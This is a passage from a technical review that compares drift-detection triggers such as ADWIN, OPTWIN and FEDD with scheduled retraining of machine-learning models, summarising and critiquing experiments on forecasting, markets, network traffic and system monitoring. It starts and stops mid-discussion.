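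The scale of the errors affects ADWIN too. It signals drift when the average errors on the two sides of a split differ by more than a threshold. At the default δ and with 100 values on each side, that threshold is at least 0.16, whatever the variance. DLinear's average squared error is 0.089, so a doubling would raise it by 0.089, which ADWIN could not detect at that split. ADWIN was also too insensitive in *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of cloud-workload forecasts, where it did no better than never updating in any of four drift scenarios.

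Retraining harmed iTransformer, possibly because 1,000 daily values contain only about ten separate 96-day periods, and a flexible network can easily learn chance patterns. PILOT had a further problem because its 48-hour windows cover only two daily forecasts. Forecasts made on consecutive days share 95 of their 96 target days, so the difference that PILOT learns to predict is small and probably mostly noise.

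A more cautious version of PILOT did better. It combines five small networks, each trained on a different definition of when to retrain, and retrains only if at least three agree. With iTransformer, its error on exchange rates was 0.0914, slightly below ADWIN's. But DLinear had an even lower error without any retraining, so changing the model would have helped an operator more than improving the trigger.

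Soriano and colleagues likewise found little benefit from updating on exchange rates. They kept most of a forecasting network fixed and adjusted a small add-on during the test. Their trigger keeps a running total of recent errors:

uₜ = λuₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ measures the latest error, and λ, between 0 and 1, makes older errors count less. The add-on learns only when the total exceeds a threshold, so the effect of one large error fades, while a lasting increase in error builds up. Averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 days, the MSE was 0.761 without updates, 0.766 with an update at every step, and 0.761 with the trigger, which updated at 7.5% to 10.4% of steps. The trigger avoided the small increase in error from constant updates but did not improve on the fixed network. A simple linear model that never updated had a lower MSE, 0.659.

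An operator can also guard against harmful retraining by testing each new model before using it. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) applies this idea to cryptocurrency markets. The old model stays in use until a new one predicts later data better. Over 48 weeks, 414 of 528 replacements failed this test, and the policy gave better forecasts than replacing the model on a calendar schedule. For 96-day forecasts, however, such a test would take more than three months.

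### Uncertainty thresholds in market forecasting

None of the policies that Kwak and colleagues compared monitors predictive uncertainty. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did use it on market data in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, but to hold updates back. Their network predicts the next day's direction, up or down, for the euro's exchange rate against the dollar and for the prices of SPY and QQQ, two funds that track US share indices. They trained it on data up to 2016 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2025.

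During the test, the network can adapt without labels in two ways. A *statistics refresh* recalculates the means and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. A *gradient update* adjusts the scale and offset of those signals to make the predictions more confident and consistent.

Each day, the uncertainty rule averages the predictive entropy over the latest 64 inputs. If the average is above the 80th percentile of its 2017–2019 values, the network skips the gradient update and only refreshes its statistics. UDD would retrain in response to the same rise. The two rules are compatible because UDD obtains new labels after an alarm, whereas these gradient updates rely on the network's own predictions, which are least reliable when it is uncertain.

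| Method | SPY | QQQ | Euro/dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Statistics refresh | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient update | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With roughly 1,400 test days, random guessing would give an accuracy between about 47.4% and 52.6% in 95% of cases. Only the gradient update on QQQ falls outside that range, and it was worse than guessing. In a separate test of forecast losses, gradient updates were significantly worse than no adaptation on both funds, and the refresh was significantly better. For the euro, Wu and colleagues report that the refresh significantly improved forecasts, but the sign of their test statistic indicates that it made them worse.

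The paper concludes that skipping updates on uncertain days prevented many failures, but its results do not show whether this rule helped. No experiment compares the network with and without the rule, and the description of the experiments reverses it, so that high uncertainty triggers gradient updates instead of preventing them.

In a second market study, *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026), "entropy" measures how far recent inputs have moved from a reference sample, not how uncertain the predictions are. On SPY, the entropy trigger led to 90 retrainings, 2% as many as daily retraining. Log loss (cross-entropy) was 0.7016 with the trigger and 0.6984 with daily retraining. Both policies did worse than always predicting a 50% chance of a rise, which gives 0.693, so the small gap between them is no evidence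 that the trigger timed retraining well.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tests whether average uncertainty shows when a market model has stopped working. The model ranks up to 100 US shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days, and a second model estimates how wrong each share's rank will be. These estimates had a correlation of about 0.19 with the actual rank errors, so they were somewhat informative about individual shares. However, their daily average was nearly useless for identifying days when the whole ranking would fail. When a bad day was paired with a good one, the average was higher on the bad day in only 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

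Averaging helps less when shares move together. If N estimates each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, their average has variance

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

The average of 84 independent shares has a standard deviation 11% as large as that of a single share. If the shares have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, this rises to 55%, and adding more shares barely lowers it. An average over several exchange rates would have the same problem.

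Sanderink built a health score mainly from the ranking's past success. Among the latest completed 20-day periods, the score distinguished good from bad results in 72% of pairs, compared with 53% for average uncertainty. These periods overlap from day to day, so past success predicts them almost automatically. The score was right in only 52% of pairs when predicting the success of the current day's ranking. Sanderink used it to pause trading rather than to retrain the model, and pausing reduced the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 2.73 to 1.93.

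Sanderink also shortened the wait for results by checking each 20-day forecast against the returns of its first five days. At the same false-alarm rate, this detected 10 of 21 breakdowns that had no visible warning in the inputs, while waiting the full 20 days detected five. When both methods detected a breakdown, the early check typically did so 25 trading days sooner. The triggers that Kwak and colleagues tested wait for all 96 days of an exchange-rate forecast. Checking the first few days instead could save about three months, if early errors are a good guide to later ones.

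## Does retraining on an alarm beat retraining on a schedule?

Periodic retraining ranked ahead of ADWIN in forecasting experiments by Kwak and colleagues. Dasari found a much larger advantage for scheduled retraining in 3,933 simulated runs, provided the model stays frozen between retrainings. Results from other experiments are more evenly split, and depend on how often each policy retrains and how much each retraining costs.

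### A limited number of slow retrainings

Dasari compared four policies: never retraining, retraining periodically, retraining when ADWIN detects a change in the model's errors, and retraining on an *error threshold*. The threshold policy retrains when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeds a limit, which is 27% on the synthetic data.

Each policy is limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, as described earlier, and cannot start one until the model from the previous retraining is in use. The classifier is linear. Halfway through the synthetic stream, the labelling rule changes abruptly, changes gradually over 1,000 steps, or starts switching back and forth every 1,000 steps.

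The real data are LUFlow, a collection of benign and malicious network traffic, and 1.35 million loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Dasari joined data from different periods into streams of 50,000 cases and then added the same artificial drifts. The table gives the accuracy after the drift began:

| Data | Model between retrainings | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retraining |
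|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Frozen | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
| Network traffic | Frozen | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.712 | 0.287 |
| Loans | Frozen | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.489 |
| Synthetic | Updated after every case | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Network traffic | Updated after every case | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| Loans | Updated after every case | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.704 | 0.715 |

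When the model learned from every case, the choice of policy hardly mattered. Dasari had decided in advance to ignore differences of less than two percentage points, and none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference that large. On the loan data, periodic retraining did slightly worse than no retraining, because each new model started from a small set of recent cases and lost what the old one had learned.

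Constant updating works this well only if labels arrive immediately, as they do in the simulation. A lender's labels arrive much later, so its model would always be learning from old cases. For the loans, the results with a frozen model are probably closer to what a lender would see.

With a frozen model, periodic retraining came first on all three data sets. Its lead over ADWIN on the loans was only 1.2 points, which is below Dasari's own threshold, and each of the real data sets supplied just three different streams. The evidence from the synthetic data is stronger because it covers ten random seeds. There the result depended on the type of drift:

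| Policy (frozen model, synthetic data) | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retraining | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

### Too few alarms, blocked alarms and false alarms

ADWIN did worst under gradual drift, which it often detects late or not at all. Dasari capped ADWIN's window at 500 values, which probably made this worse.

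Slow deployment caused further losses. When a new model took 520 steps to train and deploy, ADWIN used 23% of its retrainings, because it could not act on alarms raised during a retraining. Such an alarm may never recur, since ADWIN has already dropped the older, lower errors that made the new ones stand out.

The delay hurt scheduled retraining less. A schedule with 20 retrainings had one due every 500 steps, so a delay of 520 steps made it skip every other retraining. Schedules with 5 or 10 retrainings skipped none.

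In 51 of 54 trial configurations on card-fraud data, by contrast, ADWIN used every permitted retraining on false alarms before drift was supposed to begin. Dasari blames the rarity of fraud, which makes up 3.5% of the transactions. Rarity alone should not have this effect if errors are independent. Bursts of fraud, such as when a thief uses the same card several times, would be a better explanation.

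These alarms come from preliminary tests. Dasari left the fraud data out of the main experiment because its drift did not consistently reduce accuracy. Dasari also rejected wind farm data, which had too few suitable periods, and pump sensor data, on which the classifier was more than 99.9% accurate before and after the drift. The main experiment therefore covers only data on which drift clearly hurts a frozen model, and this favours policies that retrain often.

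The error threshold also triggered unnecessary retrainings. Before the drift, the model's error rate was about 24%. Over 200 predictions, chance moves the measured rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so it exceeds 27% about 14% of the time even without drift.

When deployment was fast, this policy used all its retrainings before the abrupt drift, and its accuracy after the drift was 0.493, about the same as without retraining. Slow deployment raised that accuracy to 0.717, but only because the policy could not use its retrainings as quickly.

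### Did the schedule win by retraining more often?

Dasari did not include a control that matched the number of retrainings, and the schedule retrained far more often than ADWIN. Averaged over all settings, the schedule used about 94% of its permitted retrainings, almost half of them after the drift began. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used 30%, mostly after the drift began. The schedule therefore had about twice as many retrainings after the drift began, when they could help.

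However, it gained 21 points of accuracy over never retraining, while ADWIN gained only 5. The number of retrainings probably explains part of this gap, and late alarms may explain much of the rest.

The comparison on recurring drift may put the schedule at a disadvantage. With ten retrainings, the schedule retrains the model every 1,000 steps, which is also how often the labelling rule switches. If the schedule counts from the start of the stream, each new model learns mainly from the rule that has just stopped applying. An interval of 900 steps might have done better. ADWIN's lead of 1.8 points is therefore weak evidence about recurring drift in general.

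The artificial drift was also severe. On the network data, the model's accuracy fell to 0.287 without retraining. Since there are only two classes, reversing every prediction of this outdated model would have given an accuracy of 0.713, slightly higher than with ADWIN's retrainings. Few real changes make a model wrong this often, so each retraining probably helped more than usual.

None of the policies monitored uncertainty, so the experiment does not show whether UDD would have beaten the schedule. UDD did beat scheduled retraining when Baier and colleagues matched the number of retrainings.

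Two other experiments compared triggered and scheduled retraining with equal numbers of retrainings, and both also favoured the trigger. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a simulated model that drifts over time, for which retraining in response to errors gave a clearly lower RMSE than retraining at regular intervals. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a program that learns when to retrain from the results of its earlier decisions. With delayed labels, it beat a fixed schedule.

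*Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* shows why such controls are needed, using a "detector" that does not detect change at all. Replacing a classifier at each of the detector's alarms still improved accuracy.

### Eight real streams with late labels

Sadeghian and colleagues compared retraining a decision tree when ADWIN detected a change in its errors with retraining it after every 2,700 cases. Every label arrived 800 cases late. They used eight real streams and five made by adding drift or faults to real data. When each retraining counted as one error (ρ = 1), the schedule had the better total on seven of the 13 streams and ADWIN on six.

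Sadeghian and colleagues give each policy's total at several values of ρ. Raising ρ by one worsens the total by exactly the number of retrainings, so the totals reveal both the number of retrainings and the accuracy:

| Real stream | Retrainings: schedule / ADWIN | Accuracy: schedule / ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 16 / 27 | 73.2% / 71.9% |
| Weather | 6 / 7 | 69.3% / 68.6% |
| Insects, abrupt | 131 / 12 | 54.7% / 52.6% |
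| Insects, gradual | 52 / 4 | 57.9% / 51.0% |
| Insects, recurring | 167 / 21 | 54.4% / 48.7% |
| Airline delays | 199 / 42 | 60.3% / 61.4% |
| Forest cover | 215 / 280 | 67.5% / 69.1% |
| Poker hands | 379 / 0 | 50.1% / 50.1% |

On the insect streams, the schedule was more accurate than ADWIN, possibly because it retrained 8 to 13 times as often. The schedule also did better on electricity prices and weather, even though it retrained less often than ADWIN there. ADWIN's alarms may have come too late on those streams, since each label arrived after a delay of 800 cases.

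Retraining on ADWIN's alarms did better on the airline data than retraining on a schedule, with about a fifth as many retrainings. On the poker-hand data, which contains no known drift, ADWIN avoided 379 useless retrainings.

Where the schedule is more accurate but retrains more often, the better choice depends on ρ. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, the schedule made about 7,200 fewer errors than ADWIN but needed 119 more retrainings, so it is better if a retraining costs less than about 60 errors. On the other two insect streams, the limit is roughly 180 errors for recurring drift and 200 for gradual drift.

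### Alerting a person or restoring the old model

An operator who receives an alarm does not have to retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a policy called RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback) that can also alert a person or go back to an earlier model:

1. When ADWIN raises an alarm, check whether enough labels have arrived since the drift began and whether accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.
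2. If either check fails, alert a person and keep the current model. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining.
3. If both checks succeed, train a new model and let it handle a fifth of new cases.
4. If the new model does about as well as the old one or better, let it handle all cases, but keep the old model ready.
5. Restore the old model if the new one does worse or the inputs look corrupted. This costs 20% as much as a retraining.
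6. Adopt the new model permanently only if it has done better than the old one by the end of the trial.

Software engineers call this kind of trial a *canary release*. The trial makes the policy slow. When labels arrive 800 cases late, about 6,400 cases pass between the start of a drift and the permanent adoption of a new model, even if ADWIN detects the drift quickly. If conditions change again before then, the new model is out of date when its trial ends.

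At ρ = 1, RAR, the cautious policy mentioned earlier, clearly beat plain ADWIN retraining on three of the 13 streams, but either the schedule or plain ADWIN had the best average total on every stream. RAR did better on four streams when each retraining counted as more errors. Three of those streams contained artificial drift. The fourth was the forest-cover data, where RAR did better if a retraining counted as between 146 and 1,706 errors. Frequent retraining was better below that range, and never retraining was better above it.

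The trial period did more harm than good in these experiments. When Sadeghian and colleagues added only the trial period to plain ADWIN retraining, the total at ρ = 1 got worse on 11 of the 13 streams and improved only on the weather data. On forest cover, the trial rejected about 57 new models per run, many of which would have been improvements. A few hundred labelled cases are a weak basis for predicting how a model will do on the next several thousand.

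RAR's ability to restore an old model should help most when a fault corrupts the inputs. To test this, Sadeghian and colleagues changed the units of some of the airline data and deleted some values. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR restored an old model because a new one had done badly after the fault began. Its total was still about 25,800 worse than that of plain ADWIN retraining. The fault did not cause this gap, since RAR's total was 28,700 worse on the original, fault-free airline data.

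RAR also suspends retraining after it detects corrupted inputs. In one test, a fault ended 500 cases before a real drift. RAR resumed retraining once the inputs had been normal for a while, but a variant with a fixed waiting time was still suspended when the drift came. RAR's accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the variant's. Sadeghian and colleagues built this data stream to produce such a situation after an earlier test had shown no difference, so the result shows only that a fixed waiting time can be too long.

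These experiments cannot show how useful it is to alert a person, because the simulation penalizes alerts but doesn't include anyone responding to them. In practice, an engineer might repair a faulty sensor or send doubtful cases to a human expert.

A simpler policy took the cost into account directly. It retrained on an ADWIN alarm only if

estimated loss of accuracy × expected number of cases until the next alarm ≥ ρ

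If accuracy has fallen by 0.05 and alarms come about 3,000 cases apart, retraining should prevent 150 errors, so the policy retrains at ρ = 100 but not at ρ = 200. At ρ = 1 and ρ = 10, this policy clearly beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At ρ = 1,000, it did better than RAR on seven and worse on five. At that setting it almost stopped retraining on forest cover, and its accuracy there fell to 42.5%, so a poor estimate of the benefit can also do harm.

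### Computer monitoring at Yahoo, Amazon and ING

Several studies have compared retraining on an alarm with retraining on a schedule for models that companies use to monitor their own computer systems. In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2024), Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues looked for unusual values in 67 records of Yahoo's internet traffic and 17 records of Amazon servers. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags values it reproduces badly.

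The drift detector was FEDD (Feature Extraction Drift Detection), which monitors the data and not the model's errors. It summarises a stretch of data by eight numbers, such as the variance and the correlation between neighbouring values, and compares them with those of an earlier stretch. The table gives the F1 score, which is high if the model finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms:

| Data | Retrained on | Never retraining | Periodic | On FEDD alarms |
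|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo traffic | All data so far | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Yahoo traffic | Recent data only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Amazon servers | All data so far | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Amazon servers | Recent data only | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Periodic retraining did at least as well as retraining on an alarm in every case, but the design made this likely. Scheduled retraining happened weekly on the Yahoo data and daily on the Amazon data, and the detector was checked at the same times, so using it could only remove retrainings from the schedule. Skipping a retraining loses accuracy wherever retraining usually helps. The scores also leave out the resources saved by skipping.

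Alarms did better at the Dutch bank ING. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied a model that ING retrains every month to forecast processor and memory use on eight machines two weeks ahead. They again used FEDD, because the bank's data rules excluded detectors that monitor errors, such as ADWIN.

Retraining on alarms needed 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than the monthly schedule. Forecasts improved for seven of the 16 series, stayed the same for one and got worse for eight. On average, the error rose by 0.8%, mostly because of one machine, whose memory forecasts got 19% worse and processor forecasts 6% worse. Without that machine, the average error fell by 0.9%.

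The machine's load changed often and briefly. After each alarm, FEDD stops monitoring until it has collected enough new data for comparison, so it missed some of these changes. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining for series like this and alarms for the rest.

ING may not need a detector to achieve these savings. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably retrained two or three times instead of six or seven. Retraining every two months would save about as much, but the study did not test such a schedule.

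Alarms and schedules also gave similar results in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025). Its detector groups malware samples into clusters and signals drift when the clusters become clearly more or less distinct from one batch to the next.

### How much energy alarms save

Fewer retrainings should also save energy, unless the detector uses up the savings. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured this for models that predict failures of hard disks at the storage company Backblaze and of computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. They retrained each model either on a schedule or when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found that the inputs had changed. The table gives the energy for training and drift detection in kilojoules, using the best version of the test for each data set:

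| Data | Schedule | Energy with schedule | Energy with alarms | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | Monthly | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| Alibaba | Weekly | 191.3 | 106.9 | 44% |
| Google | Daily | 427.0 | 393.7 | 8% |

The detectors used less than 4% of the energy, so energy use depended mainly on the number of retrainings. On the Google data, two of the three versions of the test raised so many alarms that they used more energy than daily retraining. On the Alibaba data, the version that tested all the input features found no drift and saved the most energy, but its score for separating failures from normal jobs was at least four points below those of the policies that retrained.

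The researchers picked the best version after seeing the results, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to use. Training only on recent data was a safer way to save energy, since it reduced consumption by up to about 25% and hardly affected accuracy.

The energy savings are also tiny. The 84 kilojoules saved on the Alibaba data would power a 10-watt lamp for a little over two hours. Such savings would not justify a detector on their own, though they could matter for much larger models or for companies that retrain thousands of models.

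### An "entropy" trigger that does not measure the model's uncertainty

The entropy trigger that Shikhman compared with daily retraining monitors inputs, not predictive uncertainty. Its signal is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distribution of recent inputs p and a reference distribution q:

D = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose half of a sensor's readings were high and half were low when the model was trained, and now 80% are high. Then D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If the model's predictions are equally uncertain for high and low readings, its average predictive entropy has not changed. Predictive entropy can also be high when D is zero, if the model's predictions are always uncertain.

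The trigger retrains a logistic classifier when D is more than two standard deviations above its running average. Apart from the share prices covered earlier, Shikhman tested three kinds of data:

| Data | Log loss, retraining at every step | Log loss, entropy trigger | Retrainings by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.559 | 0.561 | 30 (15% as many) |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 68 (2.7%) |
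| Heartbeats | 0.129 | 0.322 | 76 (1.5%) |

On the Wikipedia data, the trigger did slightly better than daily retraining while retraining less than 3% as often. More frequent retraining therefore doesn't always improve accuracy, and a schedule with longer intervals might have done as well as the trigger.

When the model classified the heartbeats as normal or abnormal, the trigger's loss was 2.5 times as high. Shikhman explains that the large differences between patients' heartbeats can hide the changes that matter for the diagnosis.

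Another possible reason is that 76 retrainings were too few. A model that retrains after every step can keep adapting to the current patient, which no policy with 76 retrainings could do. A schedule with 76 evenly spaced retrainings would show whether the trigger fired at bad times or too rarely, but Shikhman did not include one.

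## Why do window and threshold settings change the result so much?

The results of these experiments differ partly because their settings differ. Anyone who uses ADWIN to trigger retraining has to choose δ, whether to limit the window's length, and how much data to train the new model on.

### How much δ matters

δ enters ADWIN's cut only through a logarithm, so even a large change in δ moves the cut fairly little. The table uses the variance-based cut and an average error rate of 15%. The last column shows how many values ADWIN needs on each side of a split to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%:

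| δ | Cut with 500 values on each side | Values needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.127 | 780 |
| 0.002 | 0.156 | 1,100 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.320 | 3,300 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.377 | 4,200 |

Lowering δ from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ triples the cut, and ADWIN then needs about five times as much data. Smaller changes to δ have little effect. For example, the R package heimdall uses a default δ of 0.00002, a hundredth of the usual 0.002, which raises the cut from 0.156 to 0.186 when there are 500 values on each side.

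Winter and colleagues used all four values in the table when they ran ADWIN on model uncertainty. They set δ to 0.1 for the gas data and two of the insect streams, 0.002 for the other two insect streams, 10⁻¹⁵ for electricity and 10⁻²⁰ for Rialto. They do not explain how they chose these values.

### What extreme values do to the guarantee

δ is supposed to limit the probability of a false alarm at each test. At δ = 0.1 this limit is too weak to be useful. After the initial training, the gas stream has about 13,200 measurements left. If ADWIN runs a test after every 32nd value, the guarantee allows 41 false alarms on average. The five uncertainty methods triggered 35 to 55 retrainings, so the guarantee cannot rule out that most of them were false alarms, though in practice there should be far fewer.

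ADWIN triggered 43 to 52 retrainings on the Rialto stream at δ = 10⁻²⁰, a setting at which even one false alarm should be practically impossible. Some of these alarms probably reflect real changes in light and weather. But ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee assumes independent values between 0 and 1. Webcam images taken in quick succession look alike, so their values are unlikely to be independent, and the entropy of a ten-class prediction can exceed 1, reaching up to 3.32 bits.

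When neighbouring values are dependent, δ can become meaningless as a probability. In the earlier example, the model has a steady error rate of 10% and its errors come in runs of about 11. With 2,000 values on each side and δ = 10⁻²⁰, the cut is 0.136. That is only 3.3 standard deviations of the difference between the two averages, so the difference exceeds it by chance about once in 1,000 tests at this one split. The operator would have to lower δ to about 10⁻⁶⁴ to get the safety margin that independent errors have at δ = 0.002.

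It is therefore better to treat δ as a sensitivity setting and to measure the false-alarm rate on past data.

### When chance decides the outcome

A small change in δ can matter when a drift is barely large enough to detect. Dasari tried five values of δ between 0.05 and 0.001 on synthetic data with an abrupt drift. ADWIN raised no false alarms before the drift at 0.002, but at 0.001 it sometimes missed the drift completely. In a window of 500 values, halving δ raises the cut by at most about one percentage point, so the drift must have been close to the limit of what ADWIN could detect.

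The random seed can also change the result a lot. In Dasari's main experiment, ADWIN never detected the abrupt drift for some seeds, whatever the budget or deployment time, and used every permitted retraining for others. The error-threshold policy varied just as much. With a limit of five retrainings, it used all five before the drift for two seeds and all five after the drift for a third. Dasari warns that a setting that causes few false alarms with one seed may cause many with another.

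The best δ should also depend on the cost of retraining, since false alarms do less harm when that cost is low. Regol and colleagues ran ADWIN at significance levels of 5% and 50% on the electricity data. At a low retraining cost (ρ = 0.1), the 50% level had the lower total cost, 2.39 against 2.47. At a high retraining cost (ρ = 0.9), the 5% level had the lower total cost, 3.27 against 3.32. These gaps fit the expected pattern but are much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.25 to 0.40.

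The tenfold change in δ added only 0.17 retrainings on average. The same change can affect other tests more. On the artificial Gauss data, moving from 5% to 50% raised KSWIN's overall cost score from 0.398 to 0.953, while ADWIN's rose from 0.453 to 0.485.

### What a limit on the window's length does

A cap on the window brings back the guess about timescale that Bifet and Gavaldà wanted to spare users, because it limits how much evidence ADWIN can collect. The table shows the smallest rise from an error rate of 24% that the variance-based test can detect at an even split, with δ = 0.002 and observed error rates equal to the true ones:

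| Longest window allowed | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points |
| 4,096 | 9 points |
| 25,000 | 3.4 points |

Some libraries limit by default how many values the detector keeps. An ADWIN-style Rust detector documented on Docs.rs keeps at most 4,096. That is enough to detect large changes, but a rise from 24% to 30% could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Dasari lists a window size of 500 among the settings for ADWIN but does not define it. If this is a cap, the exact formula matters a great deal. The abrupt drift raised the error rate of a model that was not retrained by 27 points, from about 24% to 51%. The variance-based cut would require a rise of 29 points, and the Hoeffding cut 24. A version that divides δ by ln n, as in Docs.rs' *irithyll-core 1.0.0*, would require 19. Chance typically moves the observed difference by about four points in either direction,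 which could explain why detection depended on the seed.

Capping the window at 500 values would also hide most of the gradual drift. That drift took 1,000 cases, so the two halves of the window would differ by less than 10 points on average. Without a cap, and with 5,000 stable values before the drift, the variance-based test would raise an alarm after about 760 cases. However, ADWIN used 30% of its permitted retrainings under gradual drift, more than one would expect with such a cap. The setting may be something other than a cap, so it is too early to conclude that it caused ADWIN to miss drifts.

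### Where to split the data

Even without a cap, a detector compares averages over stretches of data, which can differ from conditions at any one moment. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give the example of a number whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. The two parts average 2.5 and 7.5 if the detector splits the window in the middle, and 4.5 and 9.5 if it splits after 90 steps. With the later split, the newer part describes current conditions well, but the older part averages over nearly everything that came before.

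The two averages differ by 5, half of the true change, wherever the split falls. This is one reason ADWIN finds slow drift late.

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that an alarm shows a difference between two selected stretches of data, which may or may not reflect a real change in the process that produced them. They call drift detection an ill-posed problem because people usually can't check this on real data.

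The objection matters less for retraining triggers, because past data can show whether new models did enough better to justify their cost.

Their experiments show how much the length of the training data matters. They compared ADWIN at its default settings with a schedule that restarts the model from scratch, usually every 60 cases, on 11 real streams. They used two classifiers: naive Bayes, which can learn from few cases, and a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The table gives the accuracy in percent on six of the streams:

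| Stream | Naive Bayes: ADWIN / schedule | Decision tree: ADWIN / schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 82.3 / 86.3 | 83.9 / 86.0 |
| Weather | 70.7 / 73.2 | 70.6 / 72.6 |
| Rialto | 30.3 / 34.9 | 44.5 / 53.9 |
| Insects, abrupt | 63.2 / 54.2 | 61.3 / 40.0 |
| Insects, incremental | 52.6 / 39.2 | 52.8 / 33.3 |
| Luxembourg | 55.6 / 56.3 | 85.0 / 64.0 |

The schedule won on eight of the 11 streams with naive Bayes but on only five with the decision tree. On the Luxembourg stream, for example, the tree scored 21 points lower with restarts every 32 cases than with ADWIN, while naive Bayes did about equally well under both policies. On the insect streams, 60 cases include only about ten from each of the six classes, too few for either classifier.

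These results do not show whether schedules are better or worse than ADWIN in general. A schedule of 600 cases might have outperformed ADWIN on the insect streams, and a different δ might have improved ADWIN's results on the others.

### A detector that calculates its split

Tosi and Theobald's OPTWIN chooses one split for each window length instead of testing many. It compares the means of the two sides with a t-test and their standard deviations with an F-test, so it can also react to changes in spread. For example, if a model's errors change from a mix of 0.3 and 0.7 to a mix of 0 and 1, the average can stay at 0.5, and ADWIN has no change in the mean to detect.

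The user sets a robustness value, which is the smallest change in the mean that OPTWIN should detect, measured in standard deviations of the older errors. OPTWIN uses this value and the window's length to calculate the minimum number of recent errors its tests need to detect such a change. This number determines where the window is split into older and recent errors. OPTWIN computes the splits in advance because they do not depend on the data.

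Tosi and Theobald compared the detectors on seven kinds of synthetic stream, with 30 runs each:

| Detector | Average delay | False alarms per run | F1 score for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 132 | 4.39 | 67% |
| OPTWIN, robustness 0.1 | 156 | 0.17 | 95% |
| OPTWIN, robustness 0.5 | 121 | 0.19 | 95% |
| OPTWIN, robustness 1.0 | 414 | 0.32 | 89% |

OPTWIN had far fewer false alarms than ADWIN at a similar delay, except at the highest robustness value, where it was much slower to detect drift. ADWIN ran only at its default δ, so a smaller δ might have reduced the difference in false alarms.

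In a test with an image classifier, the experimenters swapped the labels of two classes at four points in the stream. ADWIN raised 15 alarms, 11 of them false, and OPTWIN raised five, one of them false. The run took 945 seconds with ADWIN and 781 with OPTWIN, or 17% less. OPTWIN takes longer to process each value, about 10 microseconds against 6, but avoiding retraining saved much more time than this added.

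Two features of this test put ADWIN at a disadvantage. OPTWIN's implementation ignores drops in average error, so some of ADWIN's false alarms may be responses to improvement after a successful retraining. The detectors also monitored the network's loss, which can exceed 1, and ADWIN's guarantee does not cover such values.

Fewer false alarms did not always mean better predictions. On the electricity and forest-cover data, ECDD had the best average accuracy, 88.5%, although it had averaged 67 false alarms per run on the synthetic streams. ADWIN averaged 81.3%, and OPTWIN averaged between 81.6% and 84.6%. On these two datasets, frequent retraining seems to matter more for accuracy than correct alarms.

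OPTWIN also depends on its window cap. Tosi and Theobald allowed 25,000 values, but CapyMOA allows only 1,000 by default because a longer window makes the program start more slowly. At a robustness of 0.1, OPTWIN needs more than 3,000 values to calculate its split, and until then it divides the window in the middle. Under CapyMOA's default cap, it therefore never uses the calculated split at that setting. CapyMOA's default robustness of 0.5 avoids this problem because it needs much less data.

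### How much data to retrain on

An operator has to choose a second window after an alarm: the data from which the new model learns.

Keeping old data often helped in experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues. They retrained random forests at fixed intervals, either on all the data so far or only on the cases since the last retraining. Using all the data was better on eight of the 11 streams, with the largest gain on the Yoga stream, where accuracy was 79.0% instead of 62.9%. Using only recent data was better on the other three, which were electricity and both insect streams. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, it raised accuracy from 63.2% to 69.8%.

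CALIPER, the test by Fujiwara and colleagues of whether enough data has arrived since an alarm, is meant for forecasting, where the next readings depend on the current ones. With d sensors, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Put the data since the alarm on a common scale, and pair each set of readings with the one that followed it.
2. Take the readings just before the latest ones, and measure how far each earlier set is from them. Divide these distances by their average to get rᵢ.
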